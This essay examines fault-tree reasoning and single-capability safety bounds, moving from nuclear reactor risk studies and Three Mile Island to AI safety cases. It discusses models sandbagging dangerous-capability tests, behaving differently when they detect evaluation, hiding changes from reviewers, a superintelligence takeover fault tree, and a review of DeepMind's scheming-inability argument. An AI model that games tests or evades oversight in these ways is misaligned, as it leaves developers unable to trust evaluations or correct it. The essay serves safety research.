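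A model can therefore be strong in A and C but weak in B, and a single-capability bound may apply to it. But none of these studies measured how well an agent hides its changes or exploits gaps in a review process. These skills could be more or less closely linked than the benchmark scores are, and only direct tests can show which.

### One flaw in several tests

Errors in the tests can have a common cause too, such as poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, suitable tools or extra training. Suppose the company tests L, K and H with the same software, which stops the agent after ten minutes although it needs an hour. All three scores will be too low. Repeating the tests will make the scores more precise but no more accurate, because every run has the same time limit.

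A model might also underperform on purpose. If it does so only in tests of dangerous skills, its ordinary benchmark scores will look normal while several inability claims fail together. Because capabilities tend to be correlated, a model that is excellent at everything except the few skills that would restrict its release warrants further investigation, although real specialization could produce the same pattern.

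A model has to recognize which tasks are tests before it can selectively underperform on them. A model that recognizes tests can also distort results without underperforming, for instance by respecting its access limits only when it detects a test. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised both evaluation awareness and gaming as problems with current data. Either problem could affect every test that looks artificial, whichever capability it measures.

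The most troublesome shared causes come with the capability itself. An agent with H can hide a change from a reviewer, so it may also be able to hide its skills from a tester, much as the fire at Browns Ferry damaged both the cooling systems and the panel lights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the agents with L also have H, and that a test for L misses 5 percent of the agents with L alone and 60 percent of those with both. If the company measured the test's reliability on weaker agents, it will assume a miss rate of 5 percent and conclude, after one test that doesn't find L, that P(L) has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.012. The correct figure is about 0.075. More than nine out of ten of the agents with L that the test misses also have H, so nearly all the agents with L that the company clears have both dangerous capabilities.

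It is difficult to check directly whether two tests err independently. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent requires about a hundred agents that definitely have the capability. For rarer failures, direct checking becomes infeasible. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

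### Evidence that fails for different reasons

A defender of fault trees can reply that this is not a flaw in the method, because once analysts have found a shared cause, they can add it to the tree as a basic event and use the algebra to trace its effects. Blanchard and Youngblood did this in their study of steam in a reactor's containment building. They assumed that if steam disables one component, it will very probably disable identical components that do the same job. They added about 250 basic events to the plant's fault trees to cover five types of accident. With all of these events treated as certain to occur, the model produced tens of thousands of additional cut sets.

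The reply is correct that the company can add an event for "the test software is too weak" and connect it to the errors in its claims about L, K and H. But the company then needs a probability for that event, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such extra parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them. The approach also doesn't account for causes nobody has thought of.

The fire rules that the NRC adopted in 1980 do not require a probability. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, plant owners had to assume a fire in each area of the plant in turn and show that at least one system able to cool the reactor would survive. They could do this by routing the cables of the main and backup systems far enough apart. Evaluators can test their evidence in the same way, by assuming that one suspected cause is real, discarding every result that depends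 on it, and checking whether the remaining results still support the claim.

This check shows how much a second piece of evidence adds. If another laboratory repeats the company's test of L with the same software, the evaluators must discard both results when they assume that the software is too weak. If the laboratory writes its own software, its result still counts under that assumption, but not under the assumption that the agent underperforms on purpose. Extra training on the task can bring out skills that the agent did not show when prompted, so it helps against weak elicitation and perhaps against deliberate underperformance.

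Two sources of evidence have to differ in whatever makes them fail, and the programs from different AI vendors show that variety alone is not enough. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs diverse.

Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend maintaining several risk models with different assumptions, gaining confidence where the results agree and investigating where they don't. They also point out that using language models in place of human experts is circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A blind spot shared by both systems would lower the estimated risk without producing any disagreement to investigate.

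The company may therefore do best to pair a test of L with a safeguard that does not depend on what the agent chooses to show, such as withholding write access. Neither a mistake in the permission settings nor a flaw in the planning test causes the other. If each safeguard is wrong with a probability of 0.1 and a tenth of each error is shared, both are wrong with a probability of 0.018, about a third of the figure for claims that share half of their errors. The shared tenth is hard to eliminate because an agent much more capable than the company believes might go undetected by the planning test and also get around the permissions.

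## Paths that the tree leaves out

Withholding write access (W) blocks both of the company's minimal cut sets, {W, L, K, H} and {W, L, R}. So does using an agent that cannot carry out a long plan (L). Both conclusions hold only if the tree is complete, because the minimal cut sets include only paths the analyst drew, and algebra cannot reveal any that are missing.

Suppose the company also runs two simple agents. The first marks an account as unused if nobody has logged in to it for a month, and the second deletes unused accounts. Reviewers check the work of both and approve it, because each agent follows its rule exactly. One of the deleted accounts calculates bonuses once a quarter, and the pay system stops working. This is the top event T, a damaging change to a live system that nobody stops. But neither agent can plan or hide anything, and the reviewers skipped nothing. If I stands for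 two rules that combine badly, the tree becomes

T = W·L·(K·H + R) + W·I

W is still a necessary event, but L is not. If I has a probability of 0.02, independent of the other events, and the original numbers still hold, P(T) roughly doubles, from 0.00975 to about 0.0196. The claim about L no longer holds, because agents without L, which had no chance of doing the damage in the old tree, now have a 0.01 chance.

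Some models reserve a place for unlisted causes. In a "leaky noisy-or" model, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains, each known cause can produce the effect by itself, and one further cause, which is always present, stands for everything the modeller left out. The equivalent in a fault tree is an event U, "any other way", under an OR gate at the top. {U} is then a minimal cut set, so no other event can be necessary, and the cap on the probability becomes

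P(T) ≤ P(x) + P(U)

To restore the strict bound, the analyst has to show that every route inside U also needs x. Sometimes the analyst can show this from a physical law without listing the routes, as with the reactor fuel that cannot explode like a bomb. There is rarely such a law for an AI capability, so the analyst has to judge how much the list leaves out.

### The car that would not start

People are bad at this judgement. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested it with a tree of reasons why a car fails to start. They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide them among the branches of the tree. Some students saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Others saw the same tree without three of the named branches. The instructions warned both groups that the named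 branches probably didn't cover everything. A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the experiment in more detail.

Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "other". The experimenters later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
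|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | .264 | .432 | .410 | .483 |
| Fuel system | .193 | .309 | .096 | .229 |
| Engine | .076 | .116 | .051 | .073 |
| Starting system | .195 | removed | .108 | removed |
| Ignition system | .144 | removed | .248 | removed |
| Mischief | .051 | removed | .025 | removed |
| All other problems | .078 | .140 | .060 | .215 |
| Correct share for "other" | | .468 | | .441 |

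The students' figure for "other" should have risen sixfold but did not quite double. They moved only about a sixth of the missing branches' share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches still shown. A second group of students, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "other" .227 when it should have been .611.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference from the students may be due to chance. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, although they repair these faults for a living.

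In another study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. This result is the more worrying one for a hazard, because an incomplete tree can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as distort each branch's share of it.

The way the analyst divides the listed routes also matters. Presenting the same problems as two branches instead of one raised their share by about 30 percent, while adding detail to a branch changed little. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) gives a similar example, in which people judge death by homicide to be less likely than death by homicide at the hands of an acquaintance or a stranger. Tversky and Koehler built a theory around such findings in 1994. According to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013), the theory holds that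 the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole, and that the excess grows as the parts get finer. An analyst who splits the familiar routes into many branches will therefore tend to make the unlisted ones seem less likely.

The students may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, or filed an ignition fault under "battery" because that was the nearest branch left. They may also have failed to think of causes the tree didn't mention. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Their results suggest that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that unclear categories add to the problem.

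Asking people to think of more causes before they estimate can make them underestimate the missing causes even more. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding more reasons as a sign that other causes were rare. People who knew the field well relied more on the reasons themselves and were less biased, but they did not fully correct for the missing branches either. A red team's list of further routes is therefore most useful if somebody adds the routes to the tree, since the team's feeling at the end of a tiring session that there can't be many more is poor evidence.

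Two teams working separately can estimate how many routes to the hazard a fault tree leaves out. Suppose one team finds 20 routes and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's routes, so if the teams work independently and all routes are equally easy to find, it probably found about two-thirds of all routes. That puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. But teams with the same training overlook the same things, as the programmers in the N-version experiments did. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate of missing routes too low.

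### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

According to Wellock, Atomic Energy Commission official Stephen Hanauer wondered before the Reactor Safety Study began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's team narrowed an impossibly large number of accident sequences to a few it considered significant. In 1975 the team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty factor of five.

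After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed seven experts in 1977, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but said they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands, at a factor of five, were too narrow, but they declined to offer a better number.

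Some of their reasons concern data and statistics. The team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt tenfold. Other flaws made the estimate too high. For instance, the study did not account for operators improvising, as those at Browns Ferry had during the fire there. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

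The nuclear industry objected to part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low, but also that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites an industry report for the view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated", though a factor of 13 seems large enough to count as that. Both sides accepted that the study had understated its uncertainty, and they disagreed mostly about whether its estimate was too high or too low.

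Lewis and colleagues wrote that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They argued that analysts should instead be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions. They counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. Nobody had found a new accident sequence that large in the three years since the study was published. Some members of the group concluded that the missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, added a footnote doubting that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than experience alone had established. The group was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as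 little to the risk as the study claimed.

Their standard is reasonable for a total, which is still useful if an omission would raise it by 50%. It is too weak for the claim that a harm cannot happen without x, because a single omitted route that doesn't require x refutes that claim, even if the route is improbable.

The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent to Congress on 18 January. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It told its staff that any comparison with other risks must mention how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates far below what experience has shown. But it supported wider use of the method, for example to compare designs or rank accident sequences.

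### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed, and much of the core melted.

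The study had anticipated much of this. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, notes that the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings. The accident therefore revived risk assessment, which, according to the history, had been dead for the two months since the policy statement. The commissions that investigated the accident then called for greater use of the method.

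The study's probabilities are harder to judge, because a single accident cannot confirm or refute them. The accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, and *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found it consistent with the study's probability for a release that small. The study's estimate for a core melt, one in 20,000 per reactor-year, gives only a 2 percent chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years, or 10 percent at the upper end of its uncertainty range. Whether a partial melt should count is debatable.

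The study had not foreseen how the pieces would combine at Three Mile Island. Neither of the two reactors it examined came from the same manufacturer as the plant's. Risk assessments at that time also dealt mainly with steps that operators omitted or valves left in the wrong position. They made little allowance for a crew misunderstanding the state of the reactor and turning down working equipment, an error that Slovic and colleagues trace to inadequate training and poor control room design.

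"Small leak plus operator error" was accurate enough for setting priorities, but a claim that one particular failure was necessary would have been less reliable. Suppose an analyst had drawn a tree in which a small leak melts the core only if the emergency pumps fail. Pump failure would have been in every minimal cut set on that branch, and a utility with extremely reliable pumps could have argued that small leaks were no longer dangerous. The accident at Three Mile Island would have contradicted that argument, because the pumps worked and the core still partly melted.

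The forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* asks whether the study's foresight is a reason to trust forecasts about AI. It concludes that the study has little relevance, because many people already worried about reactor accidents and the study made a huge number of small, technical predictions instead of a few striking ones. That seems right about forecasting. The study's omissions are more relevant to AI. They arose because the analysts began with equipment and asked how it might fail, an approach that has little to do with reactors in particular.

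### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, has made this her main objection to fault trees. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is a standard example. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs most likely produced a brief signal in the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software did what its specification required.

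Defenders of fault trees can reply that a tree can include more than broken parts. Vesely and colleagues already distinguished a failure, in which a part breaks, from a fault, which includes a working relay that closes at the wrong moment because another part signalled it to. An analyst can therefore put "software mistakes leg movement for landing" in a tree, and anybody could have done so after the accident. But Leveson's concern is whether analysts would think of it beforehand. If they go through the parts and ask how each could fail, they will find no problem with the two account-cleaning agents, since neither does anything wrong.

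Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to which part and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The analyst considers four cases: nobody gives the command when it is needed, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
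4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including through wrong beliefs or missing feedback.

For the company, one of the commands is "delete this account". In the third step, the analyst asks when a deletion would do harm even if the second agent carries it out perfectly. One answer is "when something still needs the account". In the fourth step, the analyst finds two reasons this could happen, neither of which requires anything to break. The first agent's rule counts a month without a login as proof that nobody needs the account, and the reviewers check whether each agent followed its rule but receive no information about what depends on the account.

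STPA cannot guarantee completeness either. An analyst who leaves a controller out of the drawing in the second step will miss everything that controller could do. The method also produces no probabilities, so it cannot replace a fault tree in an argument that puts an upper limit on a risk. It is better suited to finding routes to the hazard, and the analyst can then check each one for x.

AI researchers have begun to try STPA. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent and concluded that it could find causes that less structured methods may miss. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues reviewed how STPA, fault trees and other established methods could be adapted to advanced AI, and recommended firm guarantees against outcomes that are unacceptable in any circumstances and probabilities for the rest. It is hard to say whether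 STPA finds more of the routes that matter, because nobody has a list of serious AI accidents to check it against.

### How much an unlisted path adds

When a calculated probability is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong often matters more. The physicist John Holdren made this argument about reactors in 1976. In a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote, he calls the probability of serious errors in a safety analysis "so big as to render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident".

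Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) put the argument into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Let M mean that the model, here the fault tree, is sound and includes every path. With a vertical bar for "given",

P(T) = P(T|M)·P(M) + P(T|not M)·P(not M)

Suppose the tree puts the risk at no more than 0.0001, but there is a 5 percent chance that it leaves out a path, in which case the risk would be 0.02. The total risk is then at most 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0011. This is about eleven times the tree's figure, and more than 90 percent of it comes from the possibility of a missing path.

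| Cap from the tree | Chance of a missing path | Total, if the risk is then 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5% | 0.0011 |
| 0.00001 | 5% | 0.0010 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0003 |

Making x ten times rarer, or even ruling it out, hardly changes the total, but reducing the chance of a missing path from 5 to 1 percent cuts the total by almost three-quarters. A company in this position should probably stop refining its test of L and spend the money on looking for paths to the hazard that don't require L.

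Nuclear weapons designers missed a path in 1954. Their calculations for the Castle Bravo test treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, as inert. The lithium-7 reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. More precise calculations of the reactions they knew about would not have corrected the error.

The 5 percent and the 0.02 in the formula don't come from the tree, so critics can make any system look dangerous by choosing large values. A nuclear analyst whom Slovic and colleagues quote complained in 1972 that opponents could destroy a proposal just by imagining conditions, however improbable, that led to harm. A flawed tree can also give the right answer. If the missing path were as rare as the listed ones, the risk given "not M" would be about 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and the total would barely change.

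Past failure rates can provide a check on a fault tree's estimate. About one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues, yet engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. A builder whose fault tree gave a much lower probability than that would have had to explain why this dam was so much safer than the others. AI developers have no such failure rate for catastrophes, but they could count how often earlier claims that a model could not do something turned out to be wrong.

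Analysts' confidence is a less reliable guide. When people compared causes of death and gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more frequent one, they were right only 73 percent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time. Experts can do badly too. Seven well-known engineers each gave a range that they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and none of the ranges contained it. Reviewing a tree is a different task from guessing facts, but an analyst who is 99 percent sure that a tree is complete should perhaps not enter 1 percent in the formula.

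### Reasoning with an incomplete tree

An incomplete tree is still worth using. Youngblood and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a risk assessment complete, but argue from experience that reasoning with one, supplemented by margin and defence in depth, works better than reasoning without one. Before the 1975 study, regulators picked a few extreme events, such as a large pipe break that coincided with a loss of outside power and one equipment failure, and considered a plant safe if it could withstand them. That approach tended to neglect small leaks, and the study drew attention to them even though its trees were incomplete.

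Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop that many current AI risk models may give only lower bounds on risk, since they cover only some of the scenarios. There are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Such models can still help developers rank risks or compare safeguards, but they are less suited to showing that a system is safe. That requires an upper bound, which the single-capability bound is meant to be. Cybersecurity analysts at least have a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but there is no equivalent for loss of control or biological weapons.

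A safety margin helps against unlisted paths if it applies to all of them. A containment building designed for twice the expected pressure will withstand some extra pressure whatever its source. The margins that AI developers leave below their capability thresholds cover fewer paths. If the company clears only agents that plan far worse than the damage requires, it is protected on every route that needs planning, but not on the route through the two account-cleaning agents. Youngblood and colleagues had a similar problem with cyberattacks on nuclear plants. They wanted to express margin as the difficulty of an attack, but as of 2024 they had no practical way to measure that difficulty.

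Defence in depth, the use of several successive barriers, carries over better. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactivity, even though nobody had foreseen exactly how the core would melt. The company can keep backups, limit how many accounts any agent deletes in a day, and make deletions reversible for a month. These measures would have limited the damage to the pay system even if nobody had thought of that route. They work because they act close to the outcome, where many routes converge. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no barrier that late in the sequence, because nobody can recall the copies.

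Studying near misses is a direct way to find missing paths. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The Davis-Besse operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The incident did little harm because they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. The warning did not reach the Three Mile Island operators. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues urged analysts to study such precursors as they appear, using the same methods as the Reactor Safety Study and with outside review.

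Jackson and colleagues write that near misses involving AI are not well documented. Existing incident records often lack detail about which tools or capabilities played a part, and it is hard to tell how much of an incident was due to the AI and how much to people. Developers also tend to publicize their successes. A claim about L depends on whether the system used a long plan, and that information is missing.

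With better records, the company could test its claim without a complete tree. Suppose it logs 40 near misses and all of them involve L. If these are a fair sample of the routes to damage, the company can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 7 percent of near misses occur without L. With 300 such near misses, the limit falls to 1 percent. A single near miss without L would show that the tree lacks a route, and what that route looks like. But the sample is fair only if the company notices near misses with and without L equally well, and those without L may be harder to notice. For example, deleting an account that nobody has used for a month looks like routine maintenance, and the problem appears only when bonuses are due.

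## Loss-of-control threat models

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree with a global catastrophe as its top event. In this catastrophe, an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, takes control from humanity and causes a disaster such as human extinction. Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from the existing literature and did not estimate any probabilities.

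### A fault tree for superintelligence

The top gate is an AND gate with two inputs: the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it acts unsafely. Each input requires three conditions.

| For the AI to gain a decisive advantage | For the AI to act unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can turn an AI into a superintelligence | Human efforts to make its goals safe fail |
| People build a "seed AI" that can start this process | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
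| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI |

All six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it. But some are hard to remove because they can be met in many ways. For example, people could build a seed AI by emulating a human brain or by using a new design, such as a human-level general AI or a specialist that is good only at programming and AI research. Preventing a seed AI means blocking all of these routes, plus any that fall under the catch-all branch "other seed AI".

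This catch-all sits below the AND gates, so the remaining five conditions are necessary whatever it contains. That would not be true of an "any other way" event placed directly under the top event.

Barrett and Baum break down three of the six conditions further. The other three are basic events and belong to every minimal cut set: self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. The tree therefore has necessary events, but no evaluator can test a present-day model for any of them. The first concerns what is possible, and the other two concern how a superintelligence would behave, which scholars dispute. Some have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own. Others expect catastrophe unless people make a dedicated effort to prevent it, and Stephen Omohundro argues that even the goal of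 playing chess well could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources. If the optimists are right, intelligence helps cause the catastrophe in one branch of the tree and helps prevent it in another, so a tree with intelligence as a basic event would not be coherent.

A model that cannot improve AI systems cannot be a seed AI, so it cannot start the catastrophe in this tree. This is the closest thing in the tree to a single-capability bound, and it is true by definition because Barrett and Baum limited the top event to superintelligence that arises through self-improvement. They accept that other AI scenarios may also do great harm.

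They also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who disagrees needs a different top event, "the AI gains a decisive advantage", and the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. Making the AI's goals safe would then not prevent that event, although it might greatly affect what happened next.

The choice of gates can matter as much as the choice of events. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. Their next sentence describes an AI that becomes superintelligent *and* is then not contained. Limits on self-improvement would be enough by themselves only with an AND gate. The AND gate better fits their definition of containment, which covers any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

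Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. They label the gate that joins them "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one working measure would be enough or all four are needed. Suppose that each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of failure is then 0.0001 if one working measure is enough and 0.34 if all four are needed. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. At even odds the result is 0.17, nearly all of it from the version that needs all four measures. Studying the gate would therefore be worth more than making one of the measures slightly more reliable.

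### Many conditions or many routes

The conditions in the upper layers of this tree must all hold, but many of those in the lower layers are alternatives to one another. Writers on AI risk disagree about which structure fits the whole problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats catastrophe as a conjunction of premises, so doubt about any premise lowers the overall probability. Kaj Sotala and Nate Soares hold that many separate routes lead to catastrophe, so doubt about one doesn't rule out the others.

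Logic alone cannot settle this, because an analyst can write any coherent tree both ways. Here is the tree for the company's agent again, with W for write access, L for long plans, K for knowledge of the review process, H for hiding changes and R for an account that reviewers skip:

T = W·L·K·H + W·L·R

T = W·L·(K + R)·(H + R)

Both lines describe the same hazard. The upper one lists its two minimal cut sets and looks like a choice of routes, while the lower one lists its four minimal path sets and looks like a series of conditions.

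A conjunction of premises therefore does not give a single-capability bound by itself. The bound needs a factor that is a single capability, such as L, but a premise can easily contain alternatives, as (K + R) does. Other premises may not concern capabilities at all. "Developers will have strong reasons to deploy such systems" is a claim about people, so no test of a model can refute it.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is sound, even if they are related, as long as the analyst estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. But small errors compound. Six premises at 0.9 give 0.53, while six at 0.8 give 0.26, so an analyst who makes every estimate slightly too low can halve the estimated risk without noticing.

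A long list of routes can also make a hazard look more probable than it is. Ten independent routes with a probability of 5 percent each give a total of about 40 percent. But if all ten need capability B, B has a probability of 10 percent, and each route independently has a 5 percent chance of success when B is present, the total is about 4 percent. It could not exceed 10 percent even if someone found a hundred more routes that need B. Sotala and Soares can be right that there are many routes, but refuting this bound requires at least one route that does not need B.

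Whether there is such a route depends heavily on the top event. An AI that deliberately works against its overseers probably needs some ability to plan and some way to avoid being stopped in time, whichever route it takes. Unintended disasters have much less in common, so a top event that includes them is unlikely to require any one capability.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

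In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument as outside reviewers. (Stephen Barrett, who led the review, is not the Anthony Barrett of the 2016 tree.) As a fault tree, the argument has three inputs:

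- S: the model is as good at stealth as the most skilled humans.
- A: it has at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the setting in which it operates.
- E: everything else that the harm requires, such as access to important systems.

T = S·A·E

DeepMind argues that S and A are both necessary and that the model lacks at least one of them. If both are necessary, {S} and {A} are each a path set, so the argument contains two single-capability bounds, and only one has to hold.

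This gives the claims about the model some redundancy, although shared errors in the tests would reduce it. The claim that the harm requires S and A has no such backup, and the argument depends mostly on it. If severe harm can occur without S or A, the model's test scores no longer support the conclusion. If only S is unnecessary, the argument could still rely on A.

DeepMind argues for S by comparing AI systems with employees. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to match the most skilled humans at avoiding detection to do so. It says threat modelling and examples support this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper and call the claim an intuitive analogy. They add that AI systems work faster and at greater scale than employees, and may produce more output than people can realistically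 review.

The comparison also makes the need for stealth depend on the overseers. If F stands for a failure of oversight, the tree becomes

T = A·E·(S + F)

and S is necessary only if F cannot occur. When the reviewers first read the argument, one of their doubts was that it mixes two kinds of safety argument. DeepMind calls it an inability argument, but part of it depends on human control.

### What the reviewers found

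Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the argument for three months. They first asked what DeepMind meant by severe harm, which its paper does not define. In other work, DeepMind left the exact threshold to society, so Barrett and colleagues set their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

They then looked for cases in which such harm had occurred without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The damage required privileged access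 to live systems and ordinary controls that failed to catch a mistake.

With V for a faulty change made through such a channel, the tree gains a second route:

T = S·A·E + V·F

The cut set {V, F} contains neither S nor A, so neither is necessary any longer.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves require. Both events were accidents, so they cannot refute claims about severe harm *via scheming*, the subject of much of DeepMind's paper. However, DeepMind's diagram makes the broader claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett and colleagues read this wording as intentional and based on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. CrowdStrike's update is strong evidence against that assumption. It is weaker evidence about deliberate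 sabotage, though it suggests that one damaging change may need little concealment if the ordinary checks are poor.

Part of DeepMind's argument may still hold for deliberate sabotage. The reviewers conclude that a model would probably need situational awareness to undermine safety systems on purpose, but would generally not need stealth. Situational awareness (A) may therefore be a necessary event, but the threshold is hard to set. The reviewers think the works DeepMind cites show that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but don't show that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

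Barrett and colleagues also describe a pathway that requires no bad intentions. A company starts by giving an AI low-risk work such as documentation and testing. The AI does it well, so staff give it more freedom and check it less, until it writes most of the new software and runs much of the research. People gradually lose the understanding they would need to notice a problem and step in. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a functional loss of control, which can happen even if the model remains aligned with what its developers want. A test for stealth or situational awareness cannot rule it out, because it becomes more likely as models improve and people trust them more.

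The reviewers also rated DeepMind's evidence about the model on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, by asking whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim | Judgement of Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Not established |
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | Sources support only a weaker claim |
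| The model does not robustly show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks such stealth in deployment | Weak confirmation |
| The model does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that were tested | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak confirmation |

The reviewers give no numerical estimates, because these would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. The ratings drop from moderate to weak partly because the reviewers divide a deployed system into eleven components, while DeepMind's evaluations cover only the language model.

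Even a correct claim that a model lacks a capability might not stay true for long. Situational awareness helps a model work independently, and stealth requires planning and insight into other minds, which are also useful in ordinary products. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind is therefore working to add many of the capabilities that the argument assumes are missing. Reactor analysts don't face this problem, because pump manufacturers have no commercial reason to make their pumps fail more often. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that limit to anything measurable.

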